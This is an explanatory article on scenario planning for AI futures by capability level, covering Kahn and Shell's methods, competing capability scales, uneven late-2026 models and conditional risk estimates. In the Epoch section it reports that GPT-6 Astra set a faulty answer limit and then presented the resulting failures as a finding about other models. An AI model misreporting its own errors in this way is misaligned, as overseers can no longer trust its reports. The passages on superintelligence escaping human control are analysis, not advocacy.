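# Scenario planning for AI by capability level: assistants, general AI and superintelligence

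## What a scenario is and how it differs from a forecast

Scenario planning is a way of preparing for the future by describing several distinct futures and asking what would follow in each, instead of relying on one prediction. Defence analysts in the United States developed it in the 1950s, and large companies took it up from the late 1960s. Planners can apply it to artificial intelligence (AI) by sorting futures according to how capable the best systems become. At the assistant level, AI carries out tasks that people define and check. At the general level, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), it matches most people at most cognitive tasks. At the superintelligent level, it outperforms the best human experts at nearly all of them. Forecasters disagree widely about how fast AI will move through these levels, and governments have to make decisions about schools, taxes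 and safety rules in the meantime.

### Four terms and one example

A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, stating its assumptions and what follows from them. Planners have defined the word in many ways, but Spaniol (2018), in *Defining scenario*, found that the existing definitions generally describe a possible and plausible story about the future that involves outside forces. Plausibility is a weaker requirement than probability, because a reader must be able to see how the events could happen but may still think them unlikely.

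A finance ministry might want to know when AI will reach the general level, because much of its revenue comes from taxes on office workers' wages. A point forecast gives it a single best estimate, such as a year. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, for example, the median estimate for machines that outperform humans at every task (a stricter bar than the general level) was 2047. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed such estimates for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* and found them fragile. The 2022 survey had put the same median at 2060, and the 2023 median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Even when the definition stays the same, framing the question differently can move the answer by ten to fifteen years.

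A conditional estimate is a probability or quantity given that a stated condition holds. The ministry might hear that the chance of general-level AI by 2035 is 60 percent if spending on computing power keeps growing, and 20 percent if it stalls (these numbers are invented). Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to work more in this form, since an official who hears only that the chance is 20 percent learns little about whether any particular action would change it. Spending on computing power is a critical uncertainty in this example, meaning a factor that matters greatly to the future and whose course is unknown.

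The ministry can now write scenarios around it. In one, spending grows, AI reaches the general level in 2034, firms stop hiring junior office staff, and wage-tax receipts fall before parliament agrees on a replacement. In another, investors pull out in 2029, AI stays at the assistant level into the 2040s, and the ministry has to deal with a fall in the share prices that pension funds depend on. A scenario set is two or more contrasting scenarios made to be used together.

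Both stories involve some forecasting. *Scenario planning*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, points out that anyone who groups events into one scenario implicitly forecasts that if some of them happen, the others become more likely. But a planner who makes a point forecast of 2034 commits to that specific year, while one who writes the first scenario commits only to the links between spending, capability, hiring and tax.

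### Risk and deep uncertainty

Whether planners need scenarios depends on the kind of ignorance they face. Under risk, they can list the possible outcomes and estimate a probability for each. Suppose a well costs $50 million to drill and has a one-in-five chance of striking oil worth $400 million. Its expected value is 0.2 × 400 − 50, or $30 million, and a company that drills many such wells can absorb the losses from the dry ones.

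Pierre Wack, a French economist, directed the division of the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell that studied the business environment. In *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985), he used a comparison with drilling to explain why planning at Shell had run into difficulty. Shell's managers routinely decided whether to drill without knowing what a well held, because they had geological theory, comparisons with similar structures and familiar ways to spread the risk. When Wack's team first showed them the uncertainties of the world oil market, the managers had nothing comparable to reason with.

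Under deep uncertainty, even the list of possible outcomes is in doubt. Expected value then cannot be calculated, because an outcome that nobody has listed has no assigned probability or value. A forecaster can add "something else" to the list and give it a 10 percent probability, but cannot estimate its value. In *The Use of Scenarios* (1967), the American defence strategist Herman Kahn warned that future events may not come from "the restricted list of those we have learned are possible".

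A planner who starts with a complete list can still go wrong by removing every unlikely item. Kahn and Mann (1957), in *Techniques of Systems Analysis*, told Air Force audiences that improbable events can occur in so many ways that some are sure to happen. For example, if a hundred independent events each have a 2 percent chance of occurring, the probability that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent.

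AI involves both kinds of ignorance. Sarma and colleagues find that some inputs have predictive value, such as trends in computing power and the regular improvement of performance with scale. But the field has no body of resolved AGI forecasts to calibrate new ones against, and people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* starts from the more pessimistic premise that neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods predict reliably, and proposes scenario planning as a complement to forecasting. That premise is too sweeping for next year's supply of computing power, but about right for how institutions would behave once AI reached the general level, because there is no earlier case to learn from.

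### From RAND to Shell

The word "scenario" comes from theatre and film. Mechanical Dolphin's *Scenarios, cinema, and the horizon of dreams* (2024) credits Leo Rosten, a humourist and screenwriter who also worked for RAND, with applying Hollywood's term for a film outline to his colleagues' projections. Some soldiers already used the word. In *Political-Military Scenarios*, DeWeerd (1967) recalled hearing an American general ask in 1944 for the "scenario" of a recent military event, and thinking it was a joke.

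Kahn turned the idea into a method at RAND in the 1950s, where he laid out for the Air Force alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union. He and Irwin Mann explained the reasoning in a memorandum. They found uncertainty about costs and objectives annoying, but thought the crucial uncertainty was about the environment in which a weapons system would have to work years later. They therefore wanted systems that would perform well in a wide variety of circumstances. By 1967 Kahn had defined a scenario as "a hypothetical sequence of events that could lead plausibly to the situation envisaged". Writing one made analysts deal with details they could skip in abstract argument, and the result could serve as an artificial case history where real cases were few, as with nuclear war. He said explicitly that a scenario was not a predictive device, and he advised against considering only the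 most probable situations.

DeWeerd retells an episode that shows why. In 1940 Matthew Ridgway, later a famous general, wrote an opening for a war game in which Japan began a war with a surprise air attack on the American fleet at Pearl Harbor. His fellow officers thought it too improbable to base an exercise on. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor the following year. DeWeerd also held that one mistake ruins a prediction of a single event, whereas the credible parts of a well-developed scenario make up for a weak part. This is true of the scenario's usefulness for study but not of its probability, which can only fall as the writer adds events that must all occur.

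Companies turned to scenarios after forecasts disappointed them. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) recounts that by the end of the 1960s, many corporate planners believed their firms had invested millions in futures that would never come. Wack wrote that forecasts are dangerous because they are right more often than not, yet assume that tomorrow will resemble today and so fail when a large change arrives. He gave an example from 1981, when the median forecast of five prominent American forecasters was 2.1 percent growth for the following year, but the economy shrank by 1.8 percent.

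Wack's own first scenarios failed too. For France, his team crossed two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the liberalisation of the country's oil market, but nobody could base a decision on the four scenarios that resulted. A later set for the whole group was internally consistent and covered a wide range of futures, but top management could not draw a strategy from it. The remedy was to separate critical uncertainties from what Wack called predetermined elements, events that have already happened but whose consequences have yet to unfold. For example, once heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, anyone can know that a flood will reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares several days later.

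Wack's team at Shell went through the oil-exporting countries one by one and concluded that none had both ample reserves and an ample ability to spend the proceeds, so none had a motive to pump all the oil that consumers expected to buy. The team's September 1972 scenarios therefore fell into two groups. In the first, oil supply was disrupted around 1975. For the second, the team assumed, as most managers did, that there would be enough oil, and worked out what else would have to be true. One scenario in this group required three miracles: huge discoveries everywhere at once, producers willing to drain their reserves for money they could not use, and no accident or war that called for spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of such discoveries at 30 percent in any single oil province. If the provinces were independent, the chance of such discoveries in all of just three provinces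 would be 0.3³, or under 3 percent.

Managers listened with interest, but Wack estimated that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on what they heard. He concluded that scenarios had to alter "the decision makers' assumptions about how the world works", because managers decide using mental models built from experience, and a document that left those models intact would change nothing. In the 1973 scenarios, prepared before that October's oil embargo, the planners therefore made the disruption the baseline. They also included two "phantom" scenarios, which they themselves regarded as illusions, in which the disruption came five and fifteen years later. These were meant to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too early.

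This is Wack's own account, written twelve years later, and the *Harvard Business Review* introduced it by saying only that Shell was ready for the crisis, if not for its timing. One success also doesn't prove that the method works. *Scenario planning* raises the objection that the firms that pioneered it may have been better planners to begin with, and strategy+business, a management magazine, reports that most companies that write scenarios struggle to base decisions on them. Shell's planners forecast what they took to be predetermined and used scenarios for the rest. In 1973 they were certain that oil prices would rise rapidly, whatever else happened. This contradicts a common simplification, found in Harvard Business Review (2013), that Shell's scenario planning was never really about predicting the future.

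Kahn and Wack both refused to attach probabilities to scenarios, and practitioners have argued about it ever since. Millett (2009) sets out both sides in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* Opponents say that probabilities give a false impression of precision and focus attention on the likeliest future, even though an unlikely one may pose the greatest threat. Teams also find it far easier to agree that a story is plausible than to agree on its odds. Millett, who had run more than 100 projects, mostly with a probabilistic method, replies that people typically do not treat scenarios equally, even though they should. Without probabilities, they favour the scenarios they find most interesting, which tend to reflect wishful thinking. When they assign explicit probabilities, they have to defend their judgement. His argument is strong when planners can trust their list of outcomes. Under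 deep uncertainty, assigning probabilities can still expose hidden assumptions, but planners cannot rank futures that nobody has thought of.

### Predictive, explorative and normative scenarios

This quarrel arises partly because people use the word "scenario" for different products. Börjeson and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, sort scenarios by the question the user wants answered. A predictive scenario answers "what will happen?", an explorative one "what can happen?", and a normative one "how can a specific target be reached?" They admit that Kahn would not have called a prediction a scenario, but they include the predictive type because many practitioners use the word that way.

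The finance ministry could commission all three. A predictive study would give the most likely course of AI capability and wage-tax receipts to 2040 and test how much the result changes under different assumptions. An explorative study would produce the two contrasting stories about computing investment, and perhaps a third in which AI reaches superintelligence before the tax code has adjusted to general AI. For a normative study, the ministry would set a target, such as stable revenue at any capability level, and use what planners call backcasting, which means working backwards from the target to the laws it would need and when to pass them.

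Readers often mistake one kind of AI scenario for another. The year in the title of *AI 2027*, a dated storyline, encourages them to judge it right or wrong, as they would a point forecast. Scenario sets like those of the UK government and the OECD are no longer useful if an official keeps only the most likely scenario. For *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) asked news consumers, technology developers and content creators in the European Union to write short stories, set five years ahead, about harm that generative AI might do to the news. The 119 stories they analysed are explorative, and they used them to map kinds of harm and possible remedies. Someone who read the stories as predictions would conclude that the public expects disaster, but the instructions had asked only for stories about harm.

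Treating a forecast as a scenario can also be sensible if the reader does it knowingly. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments use AGI forecasts as material for scenarios, much as defence planners prepare for an attack they consider improbable. An official who does this asks what the ministry would need to have in place if AGI arrived in 2030, rather than whether 2047 is the right year. The three kinds of scenario also fail in different ways. Events can prove a predictive scenario wrong. An explorative set fails if its stories are internally inconsistent or leave out the future that mattered, and a normative scenario fails if the path it describes would not reach the target.

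## The three capability levels and where their boundaries lie

The finance ministry's first scenario had AI reaching the general level in 2034. To plan around such a date, officials need to know what would have to be true of AI in that year. A capability level describes how well the best AI systems perform across cognitive tasks, compared with people. Cognitive tasks need no physical action, such as drafting a contract or proving a theorem. Defining a level therefore means choosing which people to compare AI with and the share of tasks on which AI must match them. Published scales differ on both points, and some add conditions such as independence from human control.

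### The three definitions

At the assistant level, AI carries out tasks that people define and check, and people remain better at most cognitive work. These two conditions usually hold together, but not always. A hospital might have a system that reads scans better than its radiologists do and still require a radiologist to sign every report. When the conditions conflict, the second determines the level, because levels describe ability. AI that matched most people at most cognitive tasks would be at the general level even if people still checked everything it produced.

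The general level covers a wide range, because the superintelligent level begins only where AI outperforms the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A system that writes, programs and keeps accounts about as well as the median professional is at the general level, and so is one that matches the top 1% of each profession. The difference matters to the ministry because the first system could replace junior office staff, while the second could replace senior partners, who each pay far more tax. A scenario writer who puts AI at the general level should also say where in the range it falls.

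"Most people" is also a low standard for specialised work. Most people cannot translate Japanese at all, so even a poor translation program outperforms them. The comparison is more informative if it includes only people who have the skill.

### Scales based on skill

In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) rate AI systems by performance, meaning how well a system does a task, and generality, meaning the range of tasks on which it performs that well. A general system is Emerging if it equals or somewhat exceeds an unskilled person. It is Competent if it reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, Expert at the 90th percentile and Exceptional at the 99th. A Superhuman system outperforms everyone, and Morris and colleagues call a general system at this level artificial superintelligence. Exceptional can still be far from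 Superhuman, because in a profession with a million members, 10,000 people are better than a system at the 99th percentile.

A narrow system can rank at the top of the scale while general systems rank near the bottom. Morris and colleagues rated AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as Superhuman at its one task, but the chatbots of September 2023 as only Emerging. The chatbots met the Competent standard on some tasks, such as short essays and simple code, but not on most.

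"Levels of AGI" does not fix the share of tasks that a system must pass, though it suggests that the share should be very high and probably below 100 percent. The choice of share can change a system's level. In an invented example, a system tested on 100 tasks reaches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on 45 tasks, the 70th on 15 and the 20th on 40. It is at or above the median on 60 tasks, so it is Competent under a simple majority rule but still Emerging under a rule that requires 90. Its average percentile is 0.45 × 99 + 0.15 × 70 + 0.40 × 20, or about 63, which hides the 40 tasks at which four in five skilled adults do better.

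Morris and colleagues also treat metacognitive abilities, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask a person for help, as prerequisites for generality. They rate autonomy on a separate scale, which runs from no AI through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to fully independent agent. Greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but users may still choose a lower one, as the hospital did.

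Aguirre (2025), a physicist who wants governments to prevent AGI from being built, makes autonomy part of its definition instead. *Keep the Future Human* defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, meaning competence at cognitive tasks. A chess program has high intelligence in this sense but lacks generality. A chatbot has generality but falls short on autonomy if it needs constant supervision. Aguirre thinks that only people currently have all three, and that a system with all three could replace them wholesale.

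Autonomy depends partly on skill, however, because errors accumulate when nobody corrects them. Aguirre gives the example of a task with 20 steps that must all succeed. If each step succeeds 97 percent of the time, the task has a 0.97²⁰, or about 54 percent, chance of success. At 90 percent per step, that chance falls to 12 percent, and at 99 percent it rises to 82 percent. A modest gain in reliability can therefore allow a system that needed supervision to work alone for long periods, so the two scales of Morris and colleagues are less independent than they appear.

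Aguirre objects to the phrase "human level" because people differ greatly in any given ability, and an AI system that equals them in some respects will be far above them in others and far below in still others. He still uses grades of capability because they mark thresholds that matter to society. Human-competitive AI performs a broad range of tasks about as well as an average person or typical professional. Expert-competitive AI performs most tasks at expert level with limited autonomy. Full AGI performs essentially all cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. Aguirre points out that no single person can do this, and that the nearest human equivalent would be a large group of leading experts working together. He reserves "superintelligence" for systems far beyond such groups.

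His full AGI is therefore at the threshold of the superintelligent level, while the Competent AGI of Morris and colleagues is at the bottom of the general level. So two forecasters who both expect "AGI by 2030" may disagree about much of what a government would need to prepare for.

### Scales based on agency or power

The Millennium Project's *AGI Background*, a briefing from a futures research organisation in Washington, sorts AI by how it acts. Narrow AI, which includes today's generative models, is a pre-trained tool. General AI would behave more like an agent, rewrite its own code, solve new problems and learn from moment to moment. Super AI would set its own goals, independently of human control. The briefing does not define any of these levels by a percentile of human skill.

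Aguirre would dispute the Millennium Project's first category, as would Morris and colleagues, because they class chatbots as general systems, though Morris and colleagues rate the 2023 versions as weak ones. People sometimes call language models narrow because developers train them to predict words. Aguirre replies that predicting text well requires so many different abilities that the resulting system is general. He is right if the purpose is to describe what the systems can do. The Millennium Project's category makes more sense as a description of how people used chatbots at the time, as tools that acted only when instructed.

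Another scale has four phases: below-human AI, human-level AI, moderately superhuman AI and superintelligence. Moderately superhuman systems regularly do things that no known person could do, but the result of a struggle for power between them and humanity would be uncertain. In the last phase, AI would win. The superintelligent level defined above covers both of these phases and so loses a real distinction, because a system that outperforms every individual expert may still be weaker than millions of experts who control factories, courts and armies. Aguirre draws much the same boundary between full AGI and superintelligence, so a planner should consider using two scenarios for the highest level.

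Both the Millennium Project and the four-phase scale define the highest level partly by an outcome. If superintelligence is by definition beyond human control, a planner cannot ask whether people would keep control of it. Definitions based on economic results have the same problem. *AGI*, a short survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, lists some, including $100 billion in profits and a 10 percent growth rate for the world economy. A finance ministry that adopted the growth definition could not ask how AGI would affect growth. METR instead defines AGI by ability, as AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, even complicated projects that take months.

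The table matches each scale to the three levels as closely as its definitions allow.

| Scale | Assistant level | General level | Superintelligent level | Where it conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Emerging | Competent, Expert, Exceptional | Superhuman | Compares AI with skilled adults, not with most people; rates autonomy separately |
| The Millennium Project | Narrow AI | General AI | Super AI | Sorts by agency, so a highly skilled tool still counts as narrow |
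| Four-phase scale | Below-human | Human-level | Moderately superhuman, superintelligent | Defines its last phase by power over humanity |
| Aguirre | Tool AI | Human-competitive, expert-competitive | Full AGI, superintelligence | Requires autonomy, and sets full AGI at the level of top experts |

Aguirre's tool AI matches its level in the table only in how people use it. He defines it as a combination of narrow AI, human-competitive general AI and guaranteed human control, so its abilities could reach the general level. He also gave two 2024 models, o1 and Claude 3.5, as examples of human-competitive AI, although they would have fallen below the general level under most of the other definitions.

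### Capability, deployment and transformation

Even when forecasters agree on a capability level, their dates may refer to different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three. The first is when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. The second is its deployment in widely used products and workflows. The third is the onset of social transformation, when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because one is predicting a capability and the other a social transformation.

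The delay between these events can be long. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector followed two to four decades later. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launching. Sarma and colleagues add that sufficiently capable AI might help deploy itself, which would shorten the delay further. But the number of users is weak evidence about the speed of the last stage, because opening an account takes minutes, while a firm that hands whole jobs to AI has to reorganise its work and decide who answers for mistakes.

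A system may also perform worse in use than in tests. Morris and colleagues estimated that DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, could draw at the Expert level, but they thought it might be only Competent in practice because most users did not know how to write instructions that produced its best work. They argue for defining AGI by potential rather than deployment, since laws and social attitudes can delay the use of a system that is already capable enough.

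Different policies should follow different events. Sarma and colleagues want capability to guide safety and security measures, because a dangerous capability can matter before many people have access to it. Labour and education policy can follow economic effects, which leave more time to observe and adjust. Tax policy is harder to time. A finance ministry loses revenue only when transformation begins, but a new tax may take years to draft and pass, so the ministry would have to start work when it sees AI being deployed, or even when it sees that the capability exists.

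Definitions affect the advice officials give as well as the dates forecasters predict. In exercises RAND ran in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median forecast for full automation of labour (2116) is 69 years later than the median for high-level machine intelligence (2047). Sarma and colleagues write in one place that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, and in another they attribute the gap to how the survey framed its questions.

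The second explanation is better. The instructions for both questions were to consider whether automation was feasible and to ignore whether anyone would adopt it. One question was about tasks and the other about occupations. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could also do every occupation, and the two dates should be close together. The 69-year gap shows how strongly researchers' answers depend on wording and is not an estimate of the time between capability and deployment.

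Sarma and colleagues define "high-level machine intelligence" in two ways. Their summary describes machines that outperform humans at every task, which is near the superintelligent level. A later chapter uses an older definition, machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is close to the general level. The 2047 median uses the first definition, so a ministry should not treat it as the expected date of general-level AI. The median for full automation has been even less stable, moving 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116, between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

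### Uneven systems in late 2026

The AI newsletter Latent Space reported at the launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that the model scored 97.6 percent on the hardest version of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. In March 2025, Aguirre had put the FrontierMath score of o3, an earlier OpenAI model, at 25 percent. He noted that such problems would take excellent mathematicians a long time, if they could solve them at all. On tasks of this kind, Astra belongs near the top of any scale of skill.

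The results were very different in ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that six leading models fell short, on every task tested, of the standard that Epoch AI, a research group, expects of its own staff. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

An October round with slightly older models illustrates such failures. Epoch gave six models 11 realistic tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65 percent of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees, and that a manager would have rejected or returned every piece of work. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis,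 than at open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on the length of other models' answers, and 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models.

The test provides limited evidence about capability levels for two reasons. Epoch's employees are specialists, and most people would also fail to meet their standard, so the result counts against expert-level ability much more than against the general level. The finding that "no task met the standard" also leaves out the easiest task, making a simple chart, which Epoch had removed from the October set because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its own work.

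Models show a similar weakness in AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models had to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published but the models had never seen. They ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and their best efforts achieved 15 percent of the published technique's gains. That percentage could change a good deal if the test used a different technique for comparison. Still, the task demands the kind of original, open-ended work that Epoch's staff also found lacking.

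People who have used these systems disagree about whether AGI has arrived. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Latent Space reported that the company's Greg Brockman thought AGI had arrived. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, answered "almost". He defined AGI as AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer. This definition excludes physical work and dealing with other people, and he acknowledges that it also excludes most actual jobs.

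Mollick asked Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It built a website covering 35 major works, with notes drawn from Auden's published criticism, which Mollick thought would have taken people months. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second looked like a children's game. Some of its readings of poems also took no account of what Auden had said about them. Each correction took minutes, but Fable detected none of the problems without help.

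That failure resembles GPT-6 Astra's mistake with the answer limit. In both cases the system did difficult work competently and then misjudged what it had produced. Morris and colleagues treat metacognitive skills, including knowing the limits of one's own abilities, as prerequisites for generality, so this weakness counts for more on their scale than a similar weakness in a subject such as geometry.

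The best systems of late 2026 are on the boundary between the assistant and general levels. They have a good claim to the general level if judged by how many separate cognitive tasks they can do as well as ordinary people, but they are still assistants if the test is doing a whole job to a professional standard with nobody checking. METR's definition would exclude them because it requires expert work on projects that last months. Their very high scores in mathematics do not make them superintelligent, since that level requires AI to outperform the best experts at virtually every cognitive task.

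### Profiles instead of rungs

One response to such unevenness is to replace levels with a profile that scores each ability separately. Sarma and colleagues describe a framework by Dan Hendrycks and others that divides intelligence into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, and compares AI with a well-educated adult in each. It gives GPT-4 (2023) an overall score of 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) 57 percent. The scores vary widely across domains, with severe weaknesses in long-term memory. The OECD's capability indicators also score abilities separately.

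Even a profile of two skills can show a different ranking from the overall score. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points on Epoch's overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 164. Astra leads in mathematics, with a record 170, but in software engineering it scores 164 to Fable's 167. A software firm that chose by the overall score would pick the model that is weaker at software engineering.

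Anyone who turns a profile back into a single number has to decide whether strengths can make up for weaknesses. Suppose a system scores 95 in nine domains and 5 in the tenth. Its average is 86, its geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores) is about 71, and its lowest score is 5. The average is a fair guide for a company that can give the weak part of the work to a person. When AI must do a whole job alone, the lowest score matters most if the job needs that ability.

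Profiles are better than levels for describing an existing system, but they are too detailed to organise scenarios. If a planner marked each of ten abilities as either high or low, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, too many to write a scenario for each. Governments use far fewer scenarios. The United Kingdom, for example, has used three trajectories. Levels remain useful as names for broad ranges of ability, if a scenario also states the important exceptions.

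The finance ministry could rewrite its 2034 scenario on these lines. AI would match the median professional in accounting, legal drafting and correspondence, but would still be poor at noticing its own mistakes. The ministry would also assume that large firms had already deployed it, since capability alone would not change wage-tax receipts. Because of AI's weakness at noticing mistakes, firms would still need people to check the accounts, and receipts would fall by less than readers might expect from the term "general level".

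## Conditional estimates and what a single overall probability hides

An official who reads the finance ministry's 2034 scenario will probably ask how likely it is. For a danger such as an AI catastrophe, they may want one number that covers every possible future. Any such number combines estimates of how likely AI is to reach each capability level with estimates of how likely the catastrophe is if it does, so two people can agree on the number while disagreeing sharply about the estimates behind it.

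### Two forecasters with the same total

If a set of levels covers every possibility and no two levels overlap, the overall probability of an outcome is a sum over the levels. Each term is the chance of a level multiplied by the chance of the outcome given that level. Statisticians call this the law of total probability. With C for catastrophe, and L₁, L₂ and L₃ for the assistant, general and superintelligent levels, it reads:

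P(C) = P(L₁) × P(C | L₁) + P(L₂) × P(C | L₂) + P(L₃) × P(C | L₃)

The vertical bar means "given". A forecaster can stop the levels from overlapping by counting only the highest level AI reaches by some date, such as 2050.

Suppose two forecasters, A and B, estimate the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. A sees a 50 percent chance that AI stays at the assistant level and a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe if it does, which contributes 0.25 percentage points to A's total. B gives the same chance of catastrophe at that level but a 60 percent chance that AI stays there, which contributes 0.30 points. Both give the general level a 35 percent chance. A puts the chance of catastrophe at that level at 4 percent and B at 3 percent, which adds 1.40 points for A and 1.05 for B.

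A and B disagree mainly about superintelligence. A gives it a 15 percent chance of arriving, with a 20 percent chance of catastrophe if it does. B gives it a 5 percent chance of arriving, with a 66 percent chance of catastrophe if it does. Superintelligence therefore contributes 3.00 percentage points to A's overall probability of catastrophe and 3.30 to B's.

| Highest level by 2050 | A: level | A: catastrophe if so | A: contribution | B: level | B: catastrophe if so | B: contribution |
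|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 50% | 0.5% | 0.25 | 60% | 0.5% | 0.30 |
| General | 35% | 4% | 1.40 | 35% | 3% | 1.05 |
| Superintelligent | 15% | 20% | 3.00 | 5% | 66% | 3.30 |
| Total | 100% | | 4.65% | 100% | | 4.65% |

The totals alone make A and B appear to agree. If both learned that superintelligence was certain to arrive by 2050, only the third row would matter, and A's estimate would rise to 20 percent and B's to 66 percent. If they learned instead that it was impossible, A's estimate would fall to 1.65 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.9 percent, and B's to 1.35 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.4 percent, making B's the lower of the two.

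A and B can also use the breakdown to decide what to argue about. Trends in computing power are evidence about whether superintelligence is coming, while experiments on whether people can control very capable systems are evidence about how dangerous it would be. A and B could agree completely on the first question and still be 46 percentage points apart on the second.

### Observing a condition and bringing it about

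The word "given" in the formula means "on learning that". In an earlier example, the ministry heard that general-level AI by 2035 had a 60 percent chance if spending on computing power kept growing and a 20 percent chance if it stalled. Investors spend more when researchers report good progress, so continued spending is partly a sign that AI was already on its way to the general level. A subsidy for data centres would pay for the spending without making the research go any better, so the figures don't show that it would triple the chance.

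An early arrival of AGI would be the same kind of evidence. Someone who learned that AGI had arrived in 2030 would infer that computing power had grown quickly, investors had kept funding it, and AGI had been easier to build than many people thought. These facts affect the risk in ways that have little to do with the date. If AGI is easy to build, for example, careless developers will soon be able to build it too.

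An invented example shows how this can mislead a government. Suppose AGI is equally likely to be easy or hard to build. It has an 80 percent chance of arriving early if it is easy and a 20 percent chance if it is hard. Early arrival adds two percentage points to the risk of catastrophe either way, because institutions have less time to prepare. The risk is 9 percent if AGI is easy and early, 7 percent if easy and late, 3 percent if hard and early, and 1 percent if hard and late.

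A forecaster who learned that AGI came early would be 80 percent sure that it was easy to build, and would put the risk at 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 3, or 7.8 percent. If the forecaster learned instead that it came late, the estimate would be 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 1, or 2.2 percent. Early and late arrival are equally likely, so the overall risk is 5 percent.

A treaty guaranteeing late arrival would change the date but not how hard AGI is to build. The chance that AGI is easy would stay at 50 percent, so the risk would fall from 5 percent to 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 1, or 4 percent. A government that read the conditional estimates as effects would expect it to fall to 2.2 percent, a cut of 2.8 points instead of one. The treaty might still be worth signing, but the government would overvalue it and neglect the larger danger that many developers could build AGI once the treaty lapsed. Statisticians write P(C | late)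 for the 2.2 percent and P(C | do(late)) for the 4 percent.

The mistake can also make a useful policy look harmful. If governments spend heavily on AI safety mainly after frightening incidents, forecasters will assign a higher risk to worlds with heavy spending than to worlds with little, even if the spending reduces risk.

Asking about policies directly reduces the problem but does not remove it. In 2023 the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop that combined four scenarios for 2030 with probability forecasts. The median probability that more than ten developers would be at the forefront of AI in 2030 was 51 percent or 68 percent, depending on whether governments adopted certain policies on computer hardware. On average, only five or six people answered each question. Even with a larger group, the 17-point gap would reflect both the effect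 of the policies and the conditions in which governments would adopt them, perhaps after an attack had alarmed them.

A question writer can separate the two by stating why the policy changes, for instance through a parliamentary vote that could have gone either way. Officials who ask for the conditional forecasts that Sarma and colleagues recommend need this detail because they want to know the effect of a choice, and an ordinary conditional estimate may not give them that.

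### Experts and superforecasters who did not converge

The Forecasting Research Institute found that people may gain little by exchanging overall probabilities. From June to October 2022, it ran a tournament for experts in various risks and for "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 20 percent chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 percent chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

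Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Some participants later blamed the format. One doubted that written comment threads suited such complex questions, and another recalled that most of their teammates were anonymous usernames.

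A second project makes the format a less convincing explanation. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the groups could summarise each other's arguments well but barely changed their estimates. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent.

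The sceptics gave a median probability of 90 percent, and the worried group 88 percent, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains. If a catastrophe requires such AI, then by the law of total probability, dividing each group's overall estimate of catastrophe by these figures gives its conditional estimate. The result is roughly 0.12 ÷ 0.90, or 0.13 percent, for the sceptics and 20 ÷ 0.88, or 23 percent, for the worried group, though dividing one median by another is only approximate. Almost none of the gap between the groups concerned whether powerful AI was coming, so better evidence on that subject could not have closed it.

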